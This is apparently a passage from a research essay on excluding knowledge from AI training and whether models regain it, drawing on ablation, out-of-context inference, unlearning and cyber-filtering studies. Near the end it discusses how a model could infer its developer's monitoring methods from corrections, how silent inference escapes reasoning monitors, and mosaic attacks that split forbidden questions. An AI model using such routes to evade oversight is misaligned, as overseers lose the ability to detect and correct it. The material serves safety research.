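For a designer deciding what to exclude, the skills that two domains share matter more than how much training in one improves the other. An AI that can divide a problem into cases and calculate expected values already has most of what it needs for Kuhn poker. Removing poker from its training would probably do little to weaken its other abilities or to stop it playing. Removing its ability to analyze cases would stop it playing, but it would also lose its ability to do mathematics.

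### Damaging the weights behind theory of mind

Researchers can also test for overlap by damaging the parts of a model that seem to handle reasoning about other minds and checking which other abilities get worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, using models of 1 to 8 billion weights and the larger Jamba. According to Stevens News, the study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025 under the title *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*.

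The tests use short stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If Sam has not looked inside, the model should predict that Sam expects chocolate. In control versions, Sam opens the bag, somebody tells Sam what is in it, or the label is correct. In other stories, someone moves an object while its owner is away.

The method works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each weight matters for such stories, using the average square of its gradient.
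2. Select a tiny share of the weights, those that matter most.
3. Take out of the selection any weights that matter just as much for ordinary web text.
4. Replace each remaining weight with the average of the unselected weights in the same part of the network.

Wu, Guo and colleagues tried changing up to 0.005% of a model's weights and reported the share that reduced theory-of-mind scores most. They describe the effect as starting at about 0.001%, or about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Equally small random changes had no effect.

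The table shows average accuracy on the stories, in per cent, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 61.7 | 49.0 | 6.14 | 7.46 |
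| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60.6 | 50.9 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.6 | 42.9 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66.9 | 43.4 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Wu, Guo and colleagues call the changes in perplexity marginal. That is fair for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, but perplexity rose by about a fifth in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which is a noticeable loss of language ability. Most of the models also did worse on MMLU, with some of the largest drops in subjects such as business ethics. And they became worse at repeating passages of up to 100 tokens, a task with no social content, especially when the passages were long.

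The proposed mechanism explains why. A model has to keep track of the order of words, and most current models do so by rotation. For each token, the network produces a query, which represents what the token is looking for, and a key, which represents what it offers to others. It treats each of these as a list of pairs of numbers and turns every pair through an angle that grows with the token's position:

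angle = position × (1/50000)^(2m/d)

Here m is the pair's number and d is the length of the list, so later pairs turn more slowly. The match between a query and a key then depends partly on the distance between their tokens. The sensitive weights had their greatest effect in the parts of the network that produce queries and keys, and they coincided with the pairs where activity was strongest.

Models normally direct spare attention to the first token of a text. After the damage, that token's key matched the queries less well, and some of the attention moved to other tokens. In one example, a part of Llama 3 that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas. Wu, Guo and colleagues found no set of weights with a comparable effect in Jamba, which does not use rotary position encoding.

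The study therefore found weights that the model uses to keep track of a text, not a module for thinking about minds. Following the stories depends heavily on these weights because the reader has to remember who saw what and when. This is evidence of overlap, but of a rather uninteresting kind, since a story about which train reaches which platform might depend on the same weights. The study does not make that comparison. It also chose the share of weights to damage that most reduced performance on the stories, which exaggerates how selective the damage was.

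The separate scores also cast doubt on whether the damage removed the idea that people can be wrong. In the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, the damage raised accuracy on the false-belief version of the bag story from 87.5% to 96%. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 66.5% when somebody had told Sam the truth, and from 41% to 17% when the bag was open. A model that had lost track of the story's details and simply answered with whatever was on the label would show this pattern.

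Other work suggests that theory of mind is closely tied to ordinary language use. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that language models integrate theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. A model that lost both would struggle with instructions of any kind. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that when the training stories cannot be solved by superficial tricks, reinforcement learning improves theory of mind and the improvement carries over to other sets of questions, as one would expect of a skill. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better than models trained without written reasoning or by imitation.

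Tests of theory of mind may not measure the ability that a designer wants to exclude. *Position* distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting what another agent will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to that agent). In its experiments, one trained model adapted to its partners better than its predictions about them would suggest. An AI could therefore fail every false-belief test and still be good at influencing people.

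### Newcomb's problem and the effect of scale

The available evidence on decision theory compares existing models. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) presents questions about situations in which someone's choice is linked to a prediction of that choice or to the choice of a similar agent.

In Newcomb's original problem, a person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A very good predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $900,000 on average, and those who take both receive $101,000. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about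 the rest of the world, therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking both yields $1,000 more either way.

AI systems may often face situations that are thought experiments for people. Two copies of the same model that negotiate with each other are likely to reason alike, so each copy's choice is evidence about the other's.

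Some of the questions measure capability and have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The rest measure attitudes, meaning which choice the model itself favours. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores leaned more towards evidential decision theory. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

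One would expect a model that reasons better in general to answer more of the capability questions correctly, but that would not show that the two abilities depend on each other. Larger models that train on more text get better at almost everything, including subjects with nothing in common, such as French spelling and organic chemistry. A statistician would ask how strongly decision theory (D) and general ability (G) are related among models of the same scale (S):

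r(D, G at equal S) = (r(D,G) − r(D,S) × r(G,S)) / √((1 − r(D,S)²)(1 − r(G,S)²))

Suppose each ability has a correlation of 0.9 with scale and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.81 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9, which is zero, so scale accounts for the whole relationship. Even a correlation as high as 0.81 would therefore be compatible with removing decision theory without any loss of competence. Comparing two equally large models, one of them trained without text on decision theory, would be far more informative.

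The capability questions also largely measure vocabulary. An AI that had never read about causal decision theory could not say what the theory recommends, however well it reasoned. But it would still have some way of making decisions, even if its builders left it without an explicit account of how it makes them. It would take one box or both in Newcomb's problem, and the two copies in the negotiation would have to choose something.

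### People who lose one kind of reasoning

Brain injuries offer a different kind of evidence, because an injury sometimes removes one ability and leaves another that looks almost identical. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient with bilateral limbic system damage* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes a man, R.M., who had lost tissue on both sides of the brain in areas involved in emotion and social behaviour.

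They gave him two types of reasoning problem with the same logical form. A social contract rule states that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. For instance, whoever borrows the car must fill the tank. A precaution rule states that anyone who does something dangerous must take a precaution. For instance, whoever handles the acid must wear gloves. Four cards each show one fact about a person, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken the rule. The correct cards are those for the person who borrowed the car and the person who did not fill the tank in the first example, and for the person who handled the acid and the person without gloves in the second.

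People without brain damage solved about 70% of both the precaution problems and the social contract problems. R.M. also solved 70% of the precaution problems, but only 39% of the social contract problems. Two other patients, with damage to some of the same areas, did well on both.

R.M.'s case shows that a person can lose this kind of social reasoning without losing logical reasoning in general. A single case can't show how often that happens, and R.M.'s injury was too large to show which area was responsible. The argument would be stronger if there were also a patient who failed only on precautions. Without one, it remains possible that social contracts place slightly heavier demands on some ability that both types of problem need, although healthy people score equally on both, which counts against this explanation.

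Patients with dementia also show opposite impairments in other kinds of social knowledge. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* compared knowledge of what social words mean with knowledge of the long-term consequences of social behaviour. Six patients were selectively worse at the meanings and one at the consequences. Social reasoning in people therefore seems to have several parts that can fail separately, and a designer might be able to exclude one of them, such as reasoning about cheating, without excluding them all.

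The human cases also show that a person can know the facts but lack the skill to use them. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* reports that people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, often still know the rules of polite behaviour but fail to follow them. They also have trouble abandoning a choice that used to bring rewards once it starts to bring losses, even though they understand the task. Similarly, an AI could be able to state what people want without being able to respond to it.

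Ordinary tests can miss such a loss. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* recounts the case of EVR, a successful accountant who suffered damage to the same region. His intelligence and memory remained above average, and he did very well on many psychological tests. Yet he went through several jobs, went bankrupt after starting a business with a man of doubtful reputation, and could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. If excluding social or strategic reasoning harmed an AI in a similar way, its MMLU score might not change.

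These patients are a better guide to unlearning than to filtering, because R.M. and EVR grew up with intact brains and learned everything else with the help of abilities they later lost. A model that never had those abilities might learn much less. Brains and language models also organize abilities differently, so abilities that are cleanly separate in a person may not be separate in a network.

### Which topics are facts and which are skills

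The evidence on game theory concerns a mostly general skill. Case analysis and, less often, the use of expected values carried over from games to mathematics, and single-player puzzles and mathematics problems produced similar gains. A filter could remove the terms and theorems of game theory with little loss of general competence, but the model would keep most of its ability to find a good move against an opponent.

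Nearly all the evidence on decision theory concerns the theories' names, arguments and recommendations, and which theory a model says it prefers. A filter could probably keep a model ignorant of all this. No experiment has tested whether such a model would choose differently when dealing with a copy of itself, which is the behaviour the exclusion is meant to change.

Knowledge of other minds is the topic most like a skill. It improves with practice, carries over to new questions, and uses some of the same processes as reading and understanding what a speaker means. The human cases suggest that parts of it can in principle be separated from logical reasoning, but in language models the damage also affected memory for text and performance on MMLU. Excluding this topic is likely to reduce general competence more than excluding any other.

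Knowledge about AI is closer to a body of facts than a skill. An AI cannot guess how a particular company monitors its models, and removing writing about AI from the training data barely changed general test scores. Recognising that a trick amounts to cheating is more of a skill, however, and it overlaps with judging human conduct.

Distant superintelligences are almost purely a matter of having met the idea, and none of these tests involves them.

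## Whether excluded knowledge comes back from what remains

Developers who remove a topic usually leave the AI's general skills in place, and the AI may use those skills to work out the missing knowledge. The exclusion would then have only delayed the AI's access to that knowledge, even if it also made the AI less competent.

Excluded knowledge can return in three ways. A filter may miss traces of the topic in documents that are mainly about something else. The AI may infer the missing knowledge from permitted facts, which is rederivation in the strict sense. Or someone may supply the knowledge in a prompt or in a document the AI reads while working. Better filtering reduces the traces but does not prevent inference, and no change to the training data can stop someone from supplying the knowledge later. Recovery after unlearning is different because the knowledge often never left the weights.

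### Traces that the filter misses

OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some French by accident. OpenAI trained it on English documents, but Rathi and Radford recount that a few of them contained short runs of French, for instance where an English writer quoted a French saying. Researchers could prompt the model to produce basic French. Radford, who had worked on GPT-2, and Rathi give this as one reason to filter single tokens instead of whole documents, since deleting every page with a French phrase would also have removed a lot of English.

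Even token filtering can leave some medical knowledge in the model if the medical words stay in the text as context, because the model is still trained to predict the words that follow them. For example, a model with some idea that warfarin thins the blood will predict "bruised" more easily after "He was taking warfarin, so even a small knock left him". Rathi and Radford warn that a model might form a usable idea of the filtered word in this way. Replacing the word with a blank prevents this but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

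A filter that misses some documents is more likely to remove every mention of a rare fact than of a common one. If a word list catches 98% of the relevant documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' did, and misses the rest at random, a fact that appears in only ten documents has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of being removed completely. A fact that appears in 5,000 documents will remain in about 100 of them. The training data could therefore lose the details of an obscure virus but would still contain the idea of a bluff.

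The compute slowdown in Rathi and Radford's experiments grew with model size, so leaks have so far mattered less as models improve. One might have expected the opposite, because a model that learns efficiently may need only a few of the surviving documents.

### Inferring a hidden fact from harmless ones

Even a filter that removed every statement of a fact would still leave other information from which a model could infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would make such an inference by itself. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distances between a place called "City 50337" and various known cities. No statement gave the place's real name or country. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single nearby city would reveal the answer.

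City 50337 was Paris, which can be identified from its distances to other cities. A place 16,900 km from Sydney lies on an enormous circle around Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance decides between them. Noisy measurements require more distances. Each statement is harmless by itself, so a filter that judges documents one at a time has no grounds for removing any of them.

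The researchers then asked about the city without giving any distances in the prompt or letting the model write out its reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned models and five hidden cities (the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. To answer that question, a model has to connect the hidden city to its country and then the country to its food.

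Treutlein and colleagues ran four other tasks of the same kind.

| What the training examples showed | What the models could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Single flips of a biased coin | Assign a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 if that was the true bias, though with low accuracy overall |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 named arithmetic functions | Write a correct definition of most of the simple ones |
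| Outputs of two functions, with no names given | Pick out the right pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Give the right hidden values an average probability of 80% |

The coin experiment shows how much evidence a model can combine from separate training examples. Distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each training example showed only one flip. Yet the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave, in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

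The odd-and-even task is closer to deduction. Suppose one example shows that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd and another shows that X2 + X3 is even. Neither example reveals the value of any one variable, but together they imply that X1 is 1.

To find out when the models made these inferences, Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 examples directly in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. This worked worse than fine-tuning in every task and essentially failed in three of the five. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the answer during training instead of recalling the examples when asked. An overseer reading a model's written reasoning would see no sign of such an inference, because the model never wrote it down.

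The method often failed. The models struggled with functions that both multiply and add. On questions that required applying one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only six percentage points. Treutlein and colleagues thought in 2024 that models were then unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge, because doing so would take far more complex inferences. Ordinary training text is also messier than thousands of paraphrased distances, and most of it is unrelated to the fact in question.

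The first of these reasons is weaker now. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, and current systems are far more capable than either. The comparison is only weak evidence of a trend, because the two models may have differed in more than size, but the result is in the expected direction. The messiness of real text is still a reason for doubt, though Treutlein and colleagues observe that its variety might also help a model make such inferences.

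How much competence an AI loses depends on what else the removed premises are useful for. To keep City 50337's identity hidden, a designer would have to remove nearly all of its distances to other cities. In the experiment this would have done no harm, since the distances had no other use, but an AI that planned deliveries would need them.

### Historical cut-offs and the 1911 test

Text written before a chosen date already excludes knowledge that came later. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed using such text to test for general intelligence, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

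Most of the premises of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that a person in free fall feels no weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. That year Einstein predicted that the sun bends starlight, but his figure was half the correct one, and he needed four more years to complete the theory. If an AI could derive a theory as deep as general relativity from these premises, it is hard to imagine a filter that could keep it from working out elementary game theory.

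A failure would be much less informative, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and much of game theory is easier than general relativity. Language models trained only on text from before a chosen date, such as Talkie and Ranke-4B, also have far less text to learn from than ordinary models, so one might miss a later discovery simply because it reasons poorly. Success would be ambiguous as well, because old books reach a training collection through scans and reprints, and a single modern preface or wrongly dated article could contain the answer.

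Historical cut-offs also happen to remove most of the topics in the original proposals. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about two-player zero-sum games in 1928, John Nash published his equilibrium in 1950, and Newcomb's problem was published in 1969. A model trained on text from before 1914 would know nothing about these ideas or about computers, although it would have read many novels about bluffing and revenge. Researchers could explain the rules of Kuhn poker to it and see whether it discovered how often to bluff. Some game theory would remain in the training text, because the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had already found the equilibrium between two competing firms in 1838. The experiment also could not measure the competence cost of excluding game theory, since the model would lack everything else people have learned since 1914.

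### A class of data that did not come back

The Arc Institute and its partners trained the model Evo 2 on DNA from across the tree of life but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Despite training on a great deal of related data, Evo 2 was poor at predicting those genomes and scored close to chance when judging the effects of mutations in the viruses' proteins, although it did well on other organisms.

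The remaining DNA apparently contained too little information relevant to these viruses. The separation may not be complete, because Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models kept improving on viral proteins as the models got larger, though much more slowly than unfiltered ones. Evo 2 also predicts sequences and does not reason in steps. A general AI that had read biology textbooks could try to fill the same gap in other ways, so the result is better evidence of how isolated the data were than of what a strong reasoner could reconstruct.

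### Supplying the knowledge again

Excluded knowledge can also come back after training, when somebody describes it to the AI. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this defeats even perfect removal, which leaves the model exactly as it would be if it had never been trained on the topic.

They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example the axioms are six features an animal may have, and three animals are defined by them:

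- a cat has ears, eyes and a tail;
- a tiger is a cat that is big and striped;
- a zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose the builders want an AI that cannot reason about tigers. They remove the concept perfectly, but the AI still knows what cats and stripes are. A user can then restore the concept by asking the AI to consider a big, striped cat.

To prevent this, the builders would have to remove one of the five features that make up a tiger. Three of those (ears, eyes and tail) also define the cat, and the other two (big and striped) also define the zebra, so the AI would lose an animal that the builders meant to keep. The logicians' method for giving up a belief leads to the same kind of choice, but here the problem arises even if the AI doesn't contain the combination that the builders want to prevent, because a user can put it together.

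In symbols, if M is the original model, M̂ the model after removal and X a question about the removed topic, the claim is that some prompt exists for which

M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

Shumailov and colleagues argue for the claim without experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their filtered models could answer questions about biology papers when the summary was in the prompt is consistent with it.

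The length of the prompt depends on the topic. Three words are enough to describe a tiger because the AI already knows all the parts. An arbitrary fact, such as the year a treaty was signed, can't be built from parts, so the prompt has to state it. A whole body of facts, such as medicine, might take a shelf of textbooks, though length is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reports on its Kimi blog that its model Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several textbooks.

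Shumailov and colleagues mainly had in mind a user who wants the AI to misbehave. Even without such a user, a task AI might get the same information while working. A contract describes what each side wants, and a trade magazine may explain how a rival firm sets its prices. The AI can also prompt itself by writing down an idea in one step of a long task and reading it in the next.

Since removal is not enough, Shumailov and colleagues recommend checking a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect these checks to be imperfect too. Whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. A person can also split a forbidden question into several innocent ones and combine the answers, which researchers call a mosaic attack. Another option is to teach the model that a topic is off limits, but this requires the builders to foresee what people will ask, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal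 which chemical recipes are worth pursuing.

Preventing an AI from relearning excluded knowledge from new text could reduce its competence more than any other part of an exclusion. An AI that may read only approved text cannot search the web or open an unexpected email, and for many jobs losing these abilities would matter more than losing the excluded topic.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the model. It also measured the effect of the exclusion, which few developers have done for a large, current system.

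In the test, a model has to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

The effect of removing the material on hacking looks larger or smaller depending on the comparison. The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version that kept the material had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the removal took away only 9.5 of them, so about five sixths of the improvement in hacking remained.

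Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the ability growing steadily during training and traced it to security content mixed into the general training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning exercises. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

What remained could have come from any of the three routes. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and the cuts affected only the later stages, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. The filter may also have missed some documents in the later stages. The test itself supplies a good deal of information, because the model receives the software's source code and a short hint.

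Still, K3 started from the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks, so old knowledge alone does not explain a score of 81%. General skill at long coding tasks likely explains much of the difference. The independent results that Franzen (2026) collects in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* fit this explanation well.

| Independent test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
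|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (practical coding tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security) | 41% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions in many subjects) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

The model improved a great deal at jobs that involve writing code, running it and correcting the errors, but only a little at answering hard questions. Exploiting a software flaw is the first kind of job. A programmer who is good at finding out why a program crashes already has much of the skill needed to make one crash on purpose, and Moonshot could hardly have removed that skill from a model it was selling for coding.

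The company aimed only to avoid putting the most advanced hacking abilities into freely available models. Filtering out more might have lowered the score further. The comparison covers only hacking, so it does not show how much this filtering weakened ordinary programming skill or how much competence heavier filtering would have removed.

### Protein design by general-purpose models

Restricting an AI's tools instead of its training may also fail to exclude an ability. Until recently, scientists designed new proteins with specialised models such as RFdiffusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general-purpose language models that do much of this work by reasoning and writing code.

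OpenAI had not excluded biology from the models' training, so this did not test whether a model can rederive excluded knowledge. It is still relevant because a designer might otherwise have assumed that a general AI needed the specialised tools to do the job.

In the laboratory tests, general and specialised models each did part of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. A specialised model then proposed amino acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and others helped choose which candidates to make. Of 322 candidates, 35 (11%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

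In another experiment, GPT-6.2 received the shapes and proposed the sequences itself. For three unpublished shapes, 14 of its 107 proteins (13%) attached. GPT-6.2 could thus do either half of the job, but OpenAI did not show it doing the whole job alone.

The results rule out simple copying, but it is difficult to tell whether the model inferred its designs or recalled similar examples from its training data, because OpenAI has not disclosed what biology its models trained on. OpenAI points out that for one of the unpublished shapes, GPT-6.2 produced two sequences that differed from each other in 44 places, and both showed signs of attaching. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明* adds that 38 of the 123 successful proteins in this experiment matched the original sequence in only 30% to 50% of places.

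The models remained poor at a related task, predicting the complete shape a given sequence will fold into. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and OpenAI's best internal model 0.38, while the specialised model ESMFold2 scored 0.93. One possible reason is that a design problem has many good answers and a prediction problem has only one. If so, an AI that lacks a body of specialised data could find one way to reach a goal long before it could reproduce the data.

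### When rederivation is likely

An AI is most likely to regain a topic if much of the knowledge it keeps bears on that topic, if it reasons well in general, and if it has time to try repeatedly. Skill and time reinforce each other. Suppose that working out an excluded idea takes ten steps and the AI gets each one right with probability p. If it makes n independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

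1 − (1 − p¹⁰)ⁿ

With p = 0.5, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is only 2%. With p = 0.8, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 90%. With p = 0.95, a single attempt succeeds more than half the time. An exclusion that holds for years against weak reasoners could therefore fail within a generation or two of better ones, even if the training data doesn't change.

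The formula assumes that the AI can recognise success. A hacking agent can test whether its program works, and Einstein could check his equations against the orbit of Mercury. An AI that speculates about minds in other galaxies has nothing to check its ideas against. More attempts would give it more ideas without making them more accurate, although an inaccurate idea might still lead to some of the dangers, such as the AI giving in to an imagined threat.

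An AI that is good at mathematics meets all the conditions for rederiving game theory and decision theory. It has the premises, the derivations are short, and it can check them. It would also have a reason to derive these theories whenever its task involved a negotiation. It might never use the term "Nash equilibrium", so a monitor that searched its reasoning for game-theory terms could miss what it had worked out.

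An AI would regain excluded knowledge of other minds mainly from being used, because every email from a customer is new evidence of what people want. An AI that designs alloys and receives its orders in a fixed format would have much less of this evidence.

A model can probably infer that it is an AI from the kinds of requests it gets, even if its training text left out the topic of AI. The particular methods a company uses to monitor its models are more like the viral genomes missing from Evo 2's training data, because general knowledge does not determine them. But an AI that noticed which of its actions led to a correction could start to narrow those methods down, much as GPT-3.5 located Paris.

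Any AI that knows some astronomy and knows that minds can be built could easily arrive at the bare idea of distant superintelligences. Modeling one in detail would take a great deal of reasoning, and would not help an AI that had been told to make two identical strawberries. Time limits therefore help more here than with the other topics. A monitor who reads the AI's written reasoning also has a fair chance of catching such a long digression, but would miss any inference that the model had already made silently in training.
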